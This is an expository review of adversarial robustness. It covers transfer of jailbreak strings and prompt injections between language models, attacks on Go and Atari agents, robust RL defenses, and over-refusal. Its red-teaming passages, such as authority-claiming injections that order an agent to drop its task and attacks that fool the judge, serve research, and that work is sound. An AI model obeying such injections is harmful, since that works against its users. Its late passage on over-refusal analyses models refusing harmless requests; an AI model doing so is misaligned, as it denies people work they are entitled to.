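*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that research on language models has moved to problems that are less clearly defined than fooling an image classifier. Nobody has a precise definition of a harmful answer, and prompts have no equivalent of ε, the limit on how much an attacker may change an image. It is not even clear what counts as an attack, since a user can get a model to produce harmful text by asking it to repeat that text.

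Testers therefore often let another language model judge the answers, but some judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is useless. An attack can fool the judge along with the victim. A defense could even include the same judge and block whatever it flags, which would earn a perfect score without making the system safe. Results are also hard to reproduce because companies change their models without notice. Attack programs are scarce too. Kurakin and colleagues found only one adaptive prompt-injection attacker that others could rerun, and it succeeded in just 2 of 80 cases against an older Gemini model.

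Rando and colleagues also report the opposite view, held by some researchers, that resisting jailbreaks is easier than classifying images robustly. A classifier has to label every image correctly, while a language model only has to avoid certain behavior, whatever the context. But a model that refuses everything would meet this requirement, so any sensible test must also measure usefulness, which is about as hard to define as harm.

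Clear definitions make only part of robustness easy to measure in games. An objective score shows whether a particular attack worked, but not whether a better one exists or, as with the pass attack, how much the loss matters. Nobody needs a judge to decide whether KataGo lost, and anyone can repeat the attack because its weights are public. But years of matches with a clear winner did not reveal KataGo's weakness to rings. Researchers also overestimated the robustness of the simulated robots, even though their return and ε are exact.

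Prompt injection is closer to games than to jailbreaks in that a program can check a tool call about as reliably as the result of a game. Gemini 4 Argon still looked perfectly robust until a stronger attacker targeted it. The main difficulty with injections is therefore the search, while jailbreaks add the difficulty of judging the answer.

Rando and colleagues suggest studying narrow, exactly defined problems to understand these failures, and studying loosely defined ones only to demonstrate an immediate danger. Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios are narrow and exactly defined. The drawback is that recording an unwanted blood pressure reading is not the kind of harm that makes people worry about prompt injection.

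## Attacks that work on agents they were not built for

Almost every attacker so far has trained or searched against its actual victim, if only by sending it prompts and reading the replies. Many attackers cannot do that. A company may close an account after a few hundred suspicious prompts, and the owner of a private Go program does not give out copies of its network. These attackers can instead build the attack on a surrogate, a similar model that anyone can download, and then try it on the real victim. An attack that works on both is said to transfer.

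The more often attacks built for one system work on another, the less protection a developer gets from keeping a model's weights secret. This transfer can also help researchers find the cause of a weakness, because two systems that fail under the same attack probably have something in common.

### One perturbation for many screens

The paddle-playing agent in the earlier example uses the same weights for every screen, so a pattern of shifts that pushes the paddle down on one screen pushes it down on all of them. A deep network's gradient changes from screen to screen, and a perturbation computed on one screen may do nothing on another. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested this on six Atari games:

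1. Take a random frame from one episode and find the smallest perturbation v that makes the agent change its action.
2. Scale v to a fixed length κ, small enough that random noise of that length hardly affects the score.
3. Add the scaled perturbation to every frame of a new episode, either of the same game or of a different game with its own agent.

Each frame s becomes s + κ · v/‖v‖, and the damage is

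impact = (normal score − score under attack) / (normal score − worst score)

where the worst score comes from choosing the worst action in every state. An impact of 0 means no harm, and 1 means the agent did as badly as it could. Korkmaz calls v a high-sensitivity direction if its impact is large while that of random noise is close to zero. Two agents share such a direction if the same perturbation damages both. This compares scores, not the angle between the directions to which each agent is most sensitive.

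The agents used double DQN. Korkmaz searched for the smallest perturbation with the Carlini–Wagner method, a standard attack on image classifiers, and with an elastic-net version that concentrates the change in fewer pixels.

| Game | Random noise | Same game, elastic-net | Same game, Carlini–Wagner | Other game, elastic-net | Other game, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
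| RoadRunner | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| JamesBond | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| TimePilot | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

*Impact of a single perturbation added to every frame, by where it came from*

With the elastic-net version, a perturbation from a single frame did serious damage in every game, and one from a different game often did about as much. The Carlini–Wagner results were much more mixed. In BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot, perturbations from another game did no more harm than noise.

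Some of the damage comes from repetition. In JamesBond, repeating one elastic-net perturbation across frames had an impact of 0.61, while computing a new one for every frame had an impact of only 0.10. The new perturbations pushed the agent toward different actions, but the repeated one kept pushing it toward the same action, and the character could no longer jump far enough to clear the obstacles.

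The random noise is also an imperfect control. It has the same total length as the perturbations but is spread over the whole screen, while the elastic-net method concentrates the change. Huang and colleagues had found concentrated changes especially harmful to Atari agents, so concentration might explain part of the result. Shuffling the pixels of each perturbation would have tested this, because it changes the direction without changing the concentration.

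Perturbations from ordinary agents also worked on agents trained with a defense by Zhang and colleagues, which penalizes an agent when a perturbation within the budget changes its action. Perturbations from the same game had an impact of 0.40 in RoadRunner, 0.76 in BankHeist and 1.00 in Pong. Those from a different game had impacts of 0.55, 0.24 and 0.66, respectively. Korkmaz concludes that the defended agents have exactly the same sensitive directions as ordinary ones.

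Later work by the same author, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024), suggests that conclusion is too strong. Korkmaz computed the gradient at every frame of ten episodes and extracted the single direction that best fits them all. Defended agents still had such directions, but in parts of the screen that did not overlap with those of ordinary agents. The main direction can differ even between two runs of the same ordinary agent. In Freeway, one run's main direction captured 99% as much of another run's sensitivity as that run's own main direction did, but in Pong it captured only 49%. Pong is also the game in which nearly every perturbation from the 2022 experiments worked. The Pong agent is probably fragile in many directions, so the success of a perturbation built for another agent is weak evidence that the two agents share a specific vulnerability.

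### The cyclic attack on other Go programs

Wang and colleagues trained an attacker to capture KataGo's rings of stones, then had it play two other programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without retraining it. Both programs were probably superhuman with the amount of search they were allowed, since they beat KataGo at 128 visits in most games.

| Victim | Search per move | Games won by the attacker |
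|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 4,096 visits | 97.3% |
| Leela Zero | up to 40,000 visits | 6.1% (8 of 132) |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 rollouts | 3.5% (5 of 142) |

A six percent win rate is low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs, and this attacker loses to beginners. The attacker was also handicapped because its search still predicted KataGo's replies, while the other programs kept playing different moves.

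Human players can adjust the attack to an opponent's actual moves, and the team's Go expert did so to beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Others have used the method against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, and *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) adds Golaxy. FineArt and Golaxy are closed programs, so attackers could learn the method on a public program and use it on a private one. The weakness to rings is thus much more widely shared than one would infer from the low win rates, which reflect how poorly one attacker's way of exploiting it transfers.

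Attacks transfer only partly even between versions of KataGo. An attacker that beat the newest network also did well against one from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one. The pass attacker became more specialized as it trained, and its win rate against the quarter-way network eventually fell to about 22%.

KataGo's creator suggested that the weakness might come from the convolutional networks that all these programs probably use. Such a network combines information from small neighborhoods of the board. It might learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and the rule might fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program learned only from self-play, so it could not have picked up the weakness by copying a convolutional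 program.

The original attacker won 2.5% of its games against the transformer program at 512 visits, and an attacker retrained against the program won far more. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the program needs 32,768 visits to play at the level of top humans, so at 512 visits it was weaker than Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo. The test hardly needed a stronger player, though, because human beginners can beat the original attacker.

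### Prompts built on open models

When Andy Zou and others introduced GCG in 2023, they reported that strings optimized on open models also jailbroke closed ones, including ChatGPT and Claude. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) reported the resulting increase in harmful answers as around 24% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2. This transfer suggested that anyone with a downloaded model could jailbreak commercial ones.

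More recent tests give much less support for that. *TAO-Attack* (2026) optimized a string on Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. The string succeeded in 82% of cases on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its success rate was low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and it may also be unusually vulnerable to strings optimized on Vicuna, because Vicuna's developers trained that model on people's conversations with ChatGPT.

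*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* measured how well prompt injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, transferred to seven other models. The test used 20 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's task from AgentDojo.

| Model | Injections built for one task | Injections built for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
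| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

*Attack success rate without further optimization*

The injections kept much of their effectiveness on models within the Qwen family but lost nearly all of it on models outside it. Similarly, the Go attacker that almost always beat KataGo won a few percent of games against other programs.

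A low transfer rate can mean that the two models have different weaknesses or that the second model is harder to attack. GPT-5 is harder to attack. When a language model wrote injections specifically for GPT-5, using feedback from it, fewer than 5% of attempts worked. But in 30% of the test cases, at least one attempt across four independent searches succeeded. The failure of injections written for other models therefore does not show that GPT-5 is safe from an attacker who can query it.

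Injections that claimed authority and ordered the agent to drop its task often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first try. They mostly failed on GPT-5, where the successful injections instead fitted in with the user's task. The two models seem to have partly different weaknesses, so someone who had studied attacks on the small model would still have had to find new ideas for the large one. In Go, by contrast, the same idea worked against every program on which experts tried it.

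Transfer is erratic even among open models. Gupta and colleagues took 16 models that accept both images and text, optimized attack strings on two at a time, and tested the strings on the other 14. The same string could succeed every time on one model and never on another.

### Shared data, shared architecture or shared training

Gupta and colleagues give a simple account of what transfer requires. Suppose a network computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input and w is its output weights. A second network stores the same information in rotated form, as Q⁻¹φ(x), and uses the weights Qᵀw. The rotation cancels, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any attack on the input harms both equally.

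An attack that adds δ to the internal representation, however, shifts the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If δ is the strongest attack on the first network and Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the second shift is on average only about √(2/(πH)) as large as the first, or about 1.2% with 4,096 dimensions.

Two models that compute similar functions can be vulnerable to the same attacks on their inputs, even if their internals are very different. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Attacks on the images transferred between classifiers with little loss, while attacks on the internal layers mostly did not. But the classifiers shared the same data, architecture and training method, so the experiment does not show which of the three made their functions similar.

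The best evidence on data comes from Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models. To measure how similar two models were, they checked how often the models agreed on which prompts were closest in meaning to each of 10,000 harmless prompts. Rotating a model's internal representations doesn't change this measure, because it depends only on which prompts are neighbors. A jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good guide to its success on another when the two were very similar, but only sometimes when they were dissimilar.

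That is only a correlation, so Angell and colleagues also changed the similarity. They trained one model on another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixing in the first model's own refusals so that it would still refuse harmful requests. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated. The imitator's architecture stayed the same, and its training data included none of the other model's answers to harmful requests. Shared training text can therefore cause transfer on its own. Imitation also makes the models' outward behavior more alike, so the experiment doesn't establish Angell and colleagues' claim that internal representations are what matters.

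Transfer between two models can be stronger in one direction than the other, so their similarity, which is the same in both directions, cannot fully explain it either. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 GCG strings on each of four open models. Strings built on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen strings did on Llama, which is harder to jailbreak. For each model, they computed a refusal direction, the difference between its average internal activity on harmful and on harmless prompts. How far a string pushed the model away from refusal was usually the best predictor of whether it would work on a new prompt. Rewarding this push during the search raised success on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1%, so the push seems to be a cause, though the effect is small.

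A GCG string pushes a language model away from refusing, whatever the request, much as one perturbation in JamesBond kept pushing the agent toward the same action whatever was on the screen. The mechanisms are similar to that extent, although Korkmaz found the direction in the pixels and Ball and colleagues found it inside the network.

Attacks do not seem to need a shared architecture to transfer. The cyclic attack also beats the transformer program, and single-task injections built on Qwen3-4B worked about as often on Qwen3-235B, which splits its work among specialized subnetworks, as on the conventional Qwen3-32B. Comparing model families is less useful, because models from one developer usually have similar data and training as well as similar architecture.

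The Atari results do not show whether the shared directions come from the games or from how the agents were designed and trained. Korkmaz attributes them to the games because they persist across agents and training algorithms. But the transfer between games suggests that network design and training method are responsible, since these were the main things those agents had in common. A fairer test would keep the game and change both. Korkmaz tested four variants of double DQN, but only on Pong, where almost any perturbation works.

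According to Tseng and colleagues, the remaining possible causes of the shared weakness in Go programs are self-play and deep learning in general. A common dataset is not the cause, because the transformer program generated its own games. The rules of Go are not enough to explain the weakness either, since people learn the same game and even beginners can defend a ring. But all the programs known to have the weakness probably learned by self-play, which rarely produces rings, and all of them use deep networks. Determining which is responsible would require a strong program that learned Go without self-play.

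## Training agents to withstand altered observations

An obvious defense against perturbed screens is adversarial training, which means including them in the agent's training. This is the standard defense for image classifiers, but it did badly at first for agents. In 2017 Behzadan and Munir attacked DQN agents during training on several Atari games. In Pong, the training raised the score under attack from −21, the lowest possible, to only −5.

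Even that gain may have depended on a weak test. Zhang and colleagues trained a Pong agent the same way, attacking half of the frames, and tested it against a ten-step PGD attack that could change each pixel by at most 1/255, one step of 8-bit brightness. The agent lost every point. Without an attack, it scored 10, compared with 21 for an ordinary agent.

### Why attacked data did not help

During adversarial training, a classifier still receives the correct label for every image, since a perturbed photograph of a cat is still labeled "cat". An agent has to discover good actions by trying them, and the attack disrupts this exploration. If the attack makes a robot fall over at the start of every episode, the robot never experiences running and so can't learn from it.

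Zhang and colleagues saw this happen with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Two agents attacked during training did not learn to hop. When tested without an attack, ordinary PPO scored 3,168, while the agent attacked on half of its training steps scored 174 and the one attacked on every step scored 6.

A second problem is that agents can learn well under attack and still gain little robustness. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* tested agents that collected their experience under attack but updated their Q-values from the true states. On two small grid worlds and a pole-balancing task, these agents did about as well under attack as agents trained with ordinary Q-learning. The attack changed which states they visited but not the update rule, which leads to much the same Q-values given enough experience.

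Most of the protection in those experiments came from the rule for choosing actions after training. The agent tracked every true state consistent with its observations and actions so far, then took the action whose worst value across those states was highest. This requires a search at every step, whereas the methods below do the extra computation during training, so the trained agent runs as fast as an ordinary one.

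### Penalizing changes in behavior

Zhang and colleagues had proved that an agent cannot lose much if its behavior barely changes within the perturbation budget. They turned this into a training method, SA-PPO, by adding a penalty to PPO's ordinary loss:

L = L_PPO + κ Σₛ max over s̃ ∈ B(s) of D_KL(π(· | s), π(· | s̃))

The sum runs over the states the agent visited, and κ is the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence, D_KL, measures how far the agent's action probabilities shift when it observes s̃ instead of s. It is easier to compute than the total variation distance in the theorem, and a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance because D_TV ≤ √(D_KL/2).

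SA-PPO avoids the problem seen in Hopper because the agent collects experience without being attacked. The program searches for harmful perturbations afterward, when it computes the loss.

For a DQN, the distance between the two action choices is either 0 or 1, which gives training no slope to follow. SA-DQN instead penalizes the lead of the best rival action:

max { max over s̃ ∈ B(s), a ≠ a* of [Q(s̃, a) − Q(s̃, a*)], −c }

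Here a* is the action the agent prefers on the true screen. The penalty reaches its minimum when a* scores at least c higher than every other action on every permitted screen.

Finding the maximum over s̃ is the hard part. A gradient search may miss the worst perturbation. Convex relaxation instead computes bounds on the network's output that hold for every allowed perturbation. It starts from each input's possible range, bounds every neuron in the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output.

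These limits are valid but often too wide. Suppose two neurons always have the same output, between 0 and 1, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that tracks each neuron separately gives a range from −1 to 1. Zhang and colleagues trained on the limits anyway, because the true value can't exceed its upper limit, so lowering the limit also lowers the highest value it could take.

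| Training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21 → −21 | 34 → 0 | 1,308 → 56 |
| Attacks on half of the frames | 10 → −21 | 25 → 0 | 1,126 → 9 |
| SA-DQN with convex relaxation | 21 → 21 | 30 → 30 | 1,235 → 1,232 |

*Score without an attack → score under ten-step PGD, with a budget of 1/255*

SA-DQN lost about a tenth of its ordinary score in Freeway and almost nothing in the other two games. On Humanoid, a walking robot with 376 sensor values, SA-PPO scored 6,624 without an attack, compared with 5,271 for ordinary PPO. Under the strongest of five attacks, SA-PPO scored 6,074 and ordinary PPO scored 884. The five attacks did not include SA-RL or PA-AD, which were developed later and account for effects further in the future.

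### Accounting for good and bad outcomes

The smoothness penalty treats all changes in behavior alike, including harmless ones. RADIAL, from 2021, penalizes only those that make things worse. Andam and colleagues, who reimplemented the main methods in one program library, describe it as PPO's own loss with one substitution. PPO gives each action an advantage A, which is how much better the action turned out than expected, and makes actions with a positive A more likely. RADIAL replaces the agent's policy with a worst-case policy π_wc. For each good action, π_wc uses the lowest probability that any permitted perturbation could cause, and for each bad action, the highest. The loss is then

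L_RADIAL = −E[min(r A, clip(r, 1 − ε_c, 1 + ε_c) A)], with r = π_wc(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

where π_old is the policy that collected the data and ε_c limits the size of each update. Convex relaxation supplies the probabilities.

Neither method accounts for an attack that continues over later steps. RADIAL calculates its advantage estimates from episodes without an attacker, so they measure how good an action is if all later observations are true. A robot that leans forward may be fine if its later readings are true but fall if the next ten are false.

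ATLA (alternating training with a learned attacker) freezes the agent and trains an attacker to minimize the agent's return, then freezes the attacker and trains the agent on the attacked episodes, and repeats. SA-ATLA uses an SA-RL attacker, and PA-ATLA uses a PA-AD attacker. The agent's loss has no extra term, so the agent learns robustness only from the attacked episodes. ATLA can therefore run into the same trouble as early adversarial training. Andam and colleagues found that training converged only when they raised the agent's perturbation budget gradually, which the original program did not do.

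WocaR, from 2022, estimates long-term damage without running any attacks. It trains an additional network, Q_w, to predict the return under the worst perturbations, using the target

y = r + γ min over â of Q_w(s′, â)

where r is the reward and â ranges over the actions that an attacker could induce in the next state s′. Training then favors actions with a high Q_w. WocaR also uses the smoothness penalty, with each state weighted by V(s) − minₐ Q_w(s, a), so the agent's behavior has to be steadiest where a mistake costs most. Andam and colleagues discovered that the published program leaves this weighting out.

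### Reweighting old episodes

Andam and colleagues' own method, Advis, needs neither an attacker nor an additional network. It reuses ordinary episodes to estimate what the agent would have earned under attack, with a statistical technique called importance sampling. Each episode gets a weight:

ρ = Π π_wc(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

The weight ρ is a product over the steps of the episode, and the average of ρ times the return estimates the return of the worst-case policy. For example, if an agent won an episode with three moves that each had a probability of 0.9, and an attacker could have reduced each probability to 0.6, the weight is (0.6/0.9)³, or about 0.3. The win then counts for less than a third as much in the estimate. Training can either raise the estimated return under attack or shrink the gap between it and the ordinary return. No version of the loss was best on every robot.

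Long episodes are difficult because the weight would be about 10⁻¹⁸ after 100 such moves. Advis therefore works with short stretches of an episode, raises the budget gradually, and uses versions of the estimate that vary less.

An attacker may also be unable to fully produce the worst-case policy, because it can show the agent only one observation at a time, and the perturbation that most suppresses a good action may differ from the one that most promotes a bad action. Advis thus trains against an approximation of the strongest attacker, and only testing against real attackers can show whether the approximation is good enough.

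Andam and colleagues ran such tests for all six methods, with the same network size and two million training steps for each agent.

| Method | Extra experience | Extra network | Counts long-term effects | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | No | No | No | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 |
| RADIAL | No | No | No | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 |
| SA-ATLA | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 |
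| PA-ATLA | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 |
| WocaR | No | Yes | Yes | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 |
| Advis | No | No | Yes | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 |

*Return without an attack → return under the most damaging learned attacker*

Advis has the highest return under attack on both robots. On HalfCheetah it leads RADIAL by only 83 points, with standard deviations above 500, so the two are practically tied. On Hopper its lead is larger, but it also has the lowest return of all six methods when there is no attack.

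Accounting for long-term effects did not reliably help. On HalfCheetah, the two methods that ignore them did far better than ATLA and WocaR. They also trained faster than PA-ATLA, which took 3.9 times as long as ordinary PPO. SA-PPO took 1.9 times as long as PPO, RADIAL took 2.0 times as long, and Advis, with a similar batch size, took 1.4 times as long.

A second evaluation reverses part of this ranking. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, tested three of the same methods on HalfCheetah with the same budget. Under the worst attack, WocaR scored highest at 2,270, followed by SA-PPO at 1,443 and RADIAL at 1,327.

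Differences between the studies could explain this. Andam and colleagues tuned every method and selected the most robust settings, while Li, Lv and colleagues trained 17 agents per method and reported the median result. Andam and colleagues also tested each method without the smoothness penalty that earlier work had often added, and much of WocaR's usual robustness may come from that penalty. In both studies, the team's own method had the best overall results, so the ranking of these defenses is still unsettled.

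### Certified returns

Tests show only how an agent fares against the attacks that someone tried. Convex relaxation can sometimes prove that no perturbation within a given bound would change the agent's action. Zhang and colleagues proved this for the SA-DQN agent in Pong on every frame of the test episodes, with a bound of 1/255, so an attacker limited to that bound could not have affected those games.

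The share of guaranteed actions was 98% in BankHeist but only 48% in RoadRunner. The share was zero for the version of SA-DQN that trains with a gradient search, although that agent also scored 21 in Pong under attack. An action may lack a guarantee only because the computed limits are too wide.

A guarantee also covers only perturbations within its budget. Korkmaz found in 2022 that perturbations concentrated in a few pixels could ruin the performance of Pong agents with the same defense. Those perturbations presumably exceeded the budget by changing some pixels by more than 1/255.

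Guaranteeing a return is harder once even a few actions can change, because each change leads to situations that the original episode never reached. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews methods for doing this. CROP, from 2022, can follow every action that an attacker might cause and take the worst result, but 20 steps with two possible actions each already give about a million paths.

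Other methods, including Li, Panda and Xiang's, limit the attacker's influence by adding noise:

1. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the agent acts on it.
2. Run this noisy agent many times without an attacker and record the returns.
3. Calculate how far an attack of size ε could shift the distribution of what the agent observes.
4. Find the lowest average return that is possible after a shift of this size, with an allowance for sampling error.

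The noise helps because it partly hides the attack. An observation that the attacker has shifted slightly could also have come from noise alone, so the agent reacts to it much as it would have anyway. The size of the shift is at most

D_TV = 2Φ(ε / 2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose returns run from 0 to 100 and the noisy agent averages 90 without an attacker. An attacker can lower that average by at most 100 times D_TV. With σ = 0.05, an attack of size ε = 0.01 gives a D_TV of 0.08, so the average return is at least 82. At ε = 0.05 the guarantee drops to about 52, and at ε = 0.1 to about 22. More noise would weaken the attack further but also make the agent play worse. The full method gets better guarantees than this calculation by using the whole distribution of recorded returns.

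The attacker's budget here covers the entire episode, whereas the Atari experiments set a budget for each frame. If the budget is a Euclidean distance, an attacker who shifts every observation by 0.1 for 1,000 steps uses 0.1 × √1,000, or about 3.2. Li, Panda and Xiang tested budgets up to 1.

Li, Panda and Xiang also assume that the attacker perturbs only the first observation, and argue that an early change affects everything after it. Kumar and others had earlier reduced more general attackers to this case for average returns. Li, Panda and Xiang apply the assumption to a different objective without a new proof.

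That objective takes risk into account. An agent that always earns 50 and one that earns 0 or 100 with equal probability have the same average, but most people would rather have the first one in charge of a power grid. Li, Panda and Xiang therefore certify

U = (1/β) log E[exp(βG)] ≈ E[G] + (β/2) Var[G]

where G is the return and a negative β penalizes variation. With β = −0.01, the first agent scores 50 and the second 38.

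Training agents to be moderately risk-averse also raised the certified returns, even the certified average return. In a spacecraft-landing task, the guarantees improved as risk aversion increased from β = −0.3 to β = −0.7, but got worse at −0.8. A machine-maintenance problem shows why. The agent observes how worn a machine is and can repair it at a cost of 2 or wait until it breaks down, which costs 5. A risk-averse agent repairs earlier, so a false reading is less likely to make it skip a needed repair. An agent that is too risk-averse, however, keeps repairing machines that are nearly new.

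### Whether robustness must cost performance

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* that robust agents don't have to give up ordinary performance, although the example of the overcautious repairer suggests they do. They extend their earlier result on Q-learning, which is that the ordinary optimal policy is also the best robust one if the true state and the false observation call for the same best action (the consistency assumption).

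Ordinary training is meant to produce that policy, but the resulting agents are still fragile. Li, Zhang and colleagues trace this to the kind of error that training minimizes. Training a DQN reduces its average error, while an attacker looks for the largest error among observations close to the true one. Imagine a thermostat that makes the wrong choice whenever the reading falls in a band 0.001 degrees wide, with one such band every 0.1 degrees. It is wrong for only 1% of readings, but an attacker who can shift the reading by 0.05 degrees can always reach a band.

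Li, Zhang and colleagues proved that this can happen in general. However small its average error, a Q-function can still have a harmful observation close to every state. If its largest error is small, only states near a real change in the best action remain vulnerable, at least in the example they constructed. They therefore trained agents to reduce the largest error. On four Atari games, these agents scored nearly the same with and without a ten-step PGD attack throughout training.

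The main question is how often the consistency assumption holds. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that exceptions are negligible in complex tasks, because they occur only near states where two actions are equally good or where the value jumps. But wherever the best action changes gradually from one region to another, such ties form a border between the regions. A thermostat set to 70 degrees has such a border at 70, and a robot in a maze may have one at every corner. In the grid world that Zhang and colleagues used in 2021, a shift of one cell was enough to change the correct move. The assumption is much more plausible for a Pong screen with a perturbation budget of 0.001.

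Li, Lv and colleagues accept the theory and ask why practice looks so different. They trained PPO agents to maximize their return under the strongest attacker they could find, and compared these with ordinary PPO and other methods:

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Worst-case training | SA-PPO | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 → 79 | 2,101 → 1,001 | 3,518 → 1,286 | 3,684 → 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 → 336 | 2,095 → 1,270 | 4,875 → 997 | 4,732 → 2,699 |
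| HalfCheetah | 5,048 → −213 | 1,412 → 1,079 | 4,780 → 1,443 | 4,837 → 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 → −3,107 | 1,709 → 1,648 | 5,367 → 2,355 | 5,024 → 2,825 |

*Return without an attack → return under the worst of six attacks*

Worst-case training reduced the ordinary return by 32% to 72%. Li, Lv and colleagues attribute this to training that follows only the local slope of the return. An attacker lowers the return wherever the policy is fragile, which leaves robust policies as isolated peaks with valleys between them. Training stops at the first peak it reaches, which may be low. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, about a third of starting policies ended up on a poor peak, although a policy that was both robust and optimal existed.

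BAR-PPO, their remedy, uses an attacker that tries to change the agent's behavior as much as possible instead of reducing its return. This fills in some of the valleys. BAR-PPO also includes the ordinary PPO objective, which encourages high returns.

In the table, most of the loss in return without an attack seems to come from training against the strongest attacker. Without an attack, SA-PPO earned about as much as ordinary PPO, and BAR-PPO earned at most 7% less. Under attack, both still lost more than a third of their return on every robot. According to the theory, an optimal policy would lose nothing, but it is unclear whether such a policy exists for these robots, because the theorem covers a finite set of actions. A robot chooses torques from a continuous range, and the best torque usually changes a little with every sensor reading.

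### Attacks that leave something to learn

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* addresses the same problem by adjusting the strength of the attack. It uses the example of a robot that must cross a narrow bridge. If an attacker scrambles its observations on open ground, the robot can recover and learn from the experience, but on the bridge the same attack makes it fall every time, however much it trains. An attack of fixed strength is therefore either too weak on open ground or too strong on the bridge.

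The proposed rule limits how much of the achievable return an attack may destroy from any state s and action a:

Q_attack(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α [Q_normal(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a)]

Each Q is the best return an agent could earn after adapting to one of three conditions: the chosen attack, the worst permitted attack, or no attack. If an agent could earn 100 with no attack and 0 under the worst attack, α = 0.6 means the chosen attack must still allow a return of 60.

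These best returns are unknown in a real task, so the method estimates them with a slowly updated copy of the agent. A network predicts the return for each attack size, and the method searches for the largest size that satisfies the rule. It then picks the actual size at random, mostly within that limit, because the network must also train on stronger attacks.

On HalfCheetah, agents did well with α between 0.3 and 0.7, and best with 0.6. Agents trained at a single attack size were robust mainly at that size. Choosing the size at random made agents robust to a wider range of sizes but lowered their returns, with or without an attack. These results come from one robot and three training runs per setting, and the main comparison used the same kind of gradient attack for training and testing. They show that adjusting the attack strength makes training easier, but a learned attacker such as SA-RL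 would test the finished agent more severely.

### Brightness, rotation and refusals

Robust training can have drawbacks that an agent's return on unaltered screens does not measure. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), Korkmaz altered Atari screens in ways that did not depend on the agent, such as changing the brightness or rotating the picture. Adversarially trained agents were more sensitive to these changes than ordinary agents.

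Robust training might not help here because it covered only pixel changes of up to 1/255, and noticeably brightening a screen or turning it by a few degrees changes many pixels by far more. It is less clear why the training does harm. It may have moved some of the agents' sensitivity instead of removing it, since Korkmaz's 2024 work found that defended agents were still sensitive to some directions, but in different parts of the screen from ordinary agents. A real robot's camera will encounter changing light far more often than an attacker, so for many uses robust training could do more harm than good.

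Safety training for language models has a similar drawback. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests also refuse some harmless ones that resemble them, which researchers call over-refusal. Filters that are separate from the model can also block harmless text. False alarms from one such filter, PIGuard, nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks that Nasr and colleagues' agent completed.

Some over-refusal resembles the caution of the grid-world agents that plan for the worst. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning* reports that such an agent can be too careful when nobody is attacking, because it can rarely narrow down its position to a single cell. A chatbot asked about lethal doses may be unable to tell a nurse from a poisoner. If it must plan for the worst, it refuses, and the nurse gets no answer. The right answer depends on who is asking, so the consistency assumption does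 not hold, and better training cannot make the model both safe and helpful here unless it gets more information. Refusing to explain how to kill a frozen computer program is a different mistake, because the text itself makes the harmless meaning clear. It is more like the Pong agent's mistake, and better training could correct it without making the model less safe.

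## Training against attackers that keep adapting

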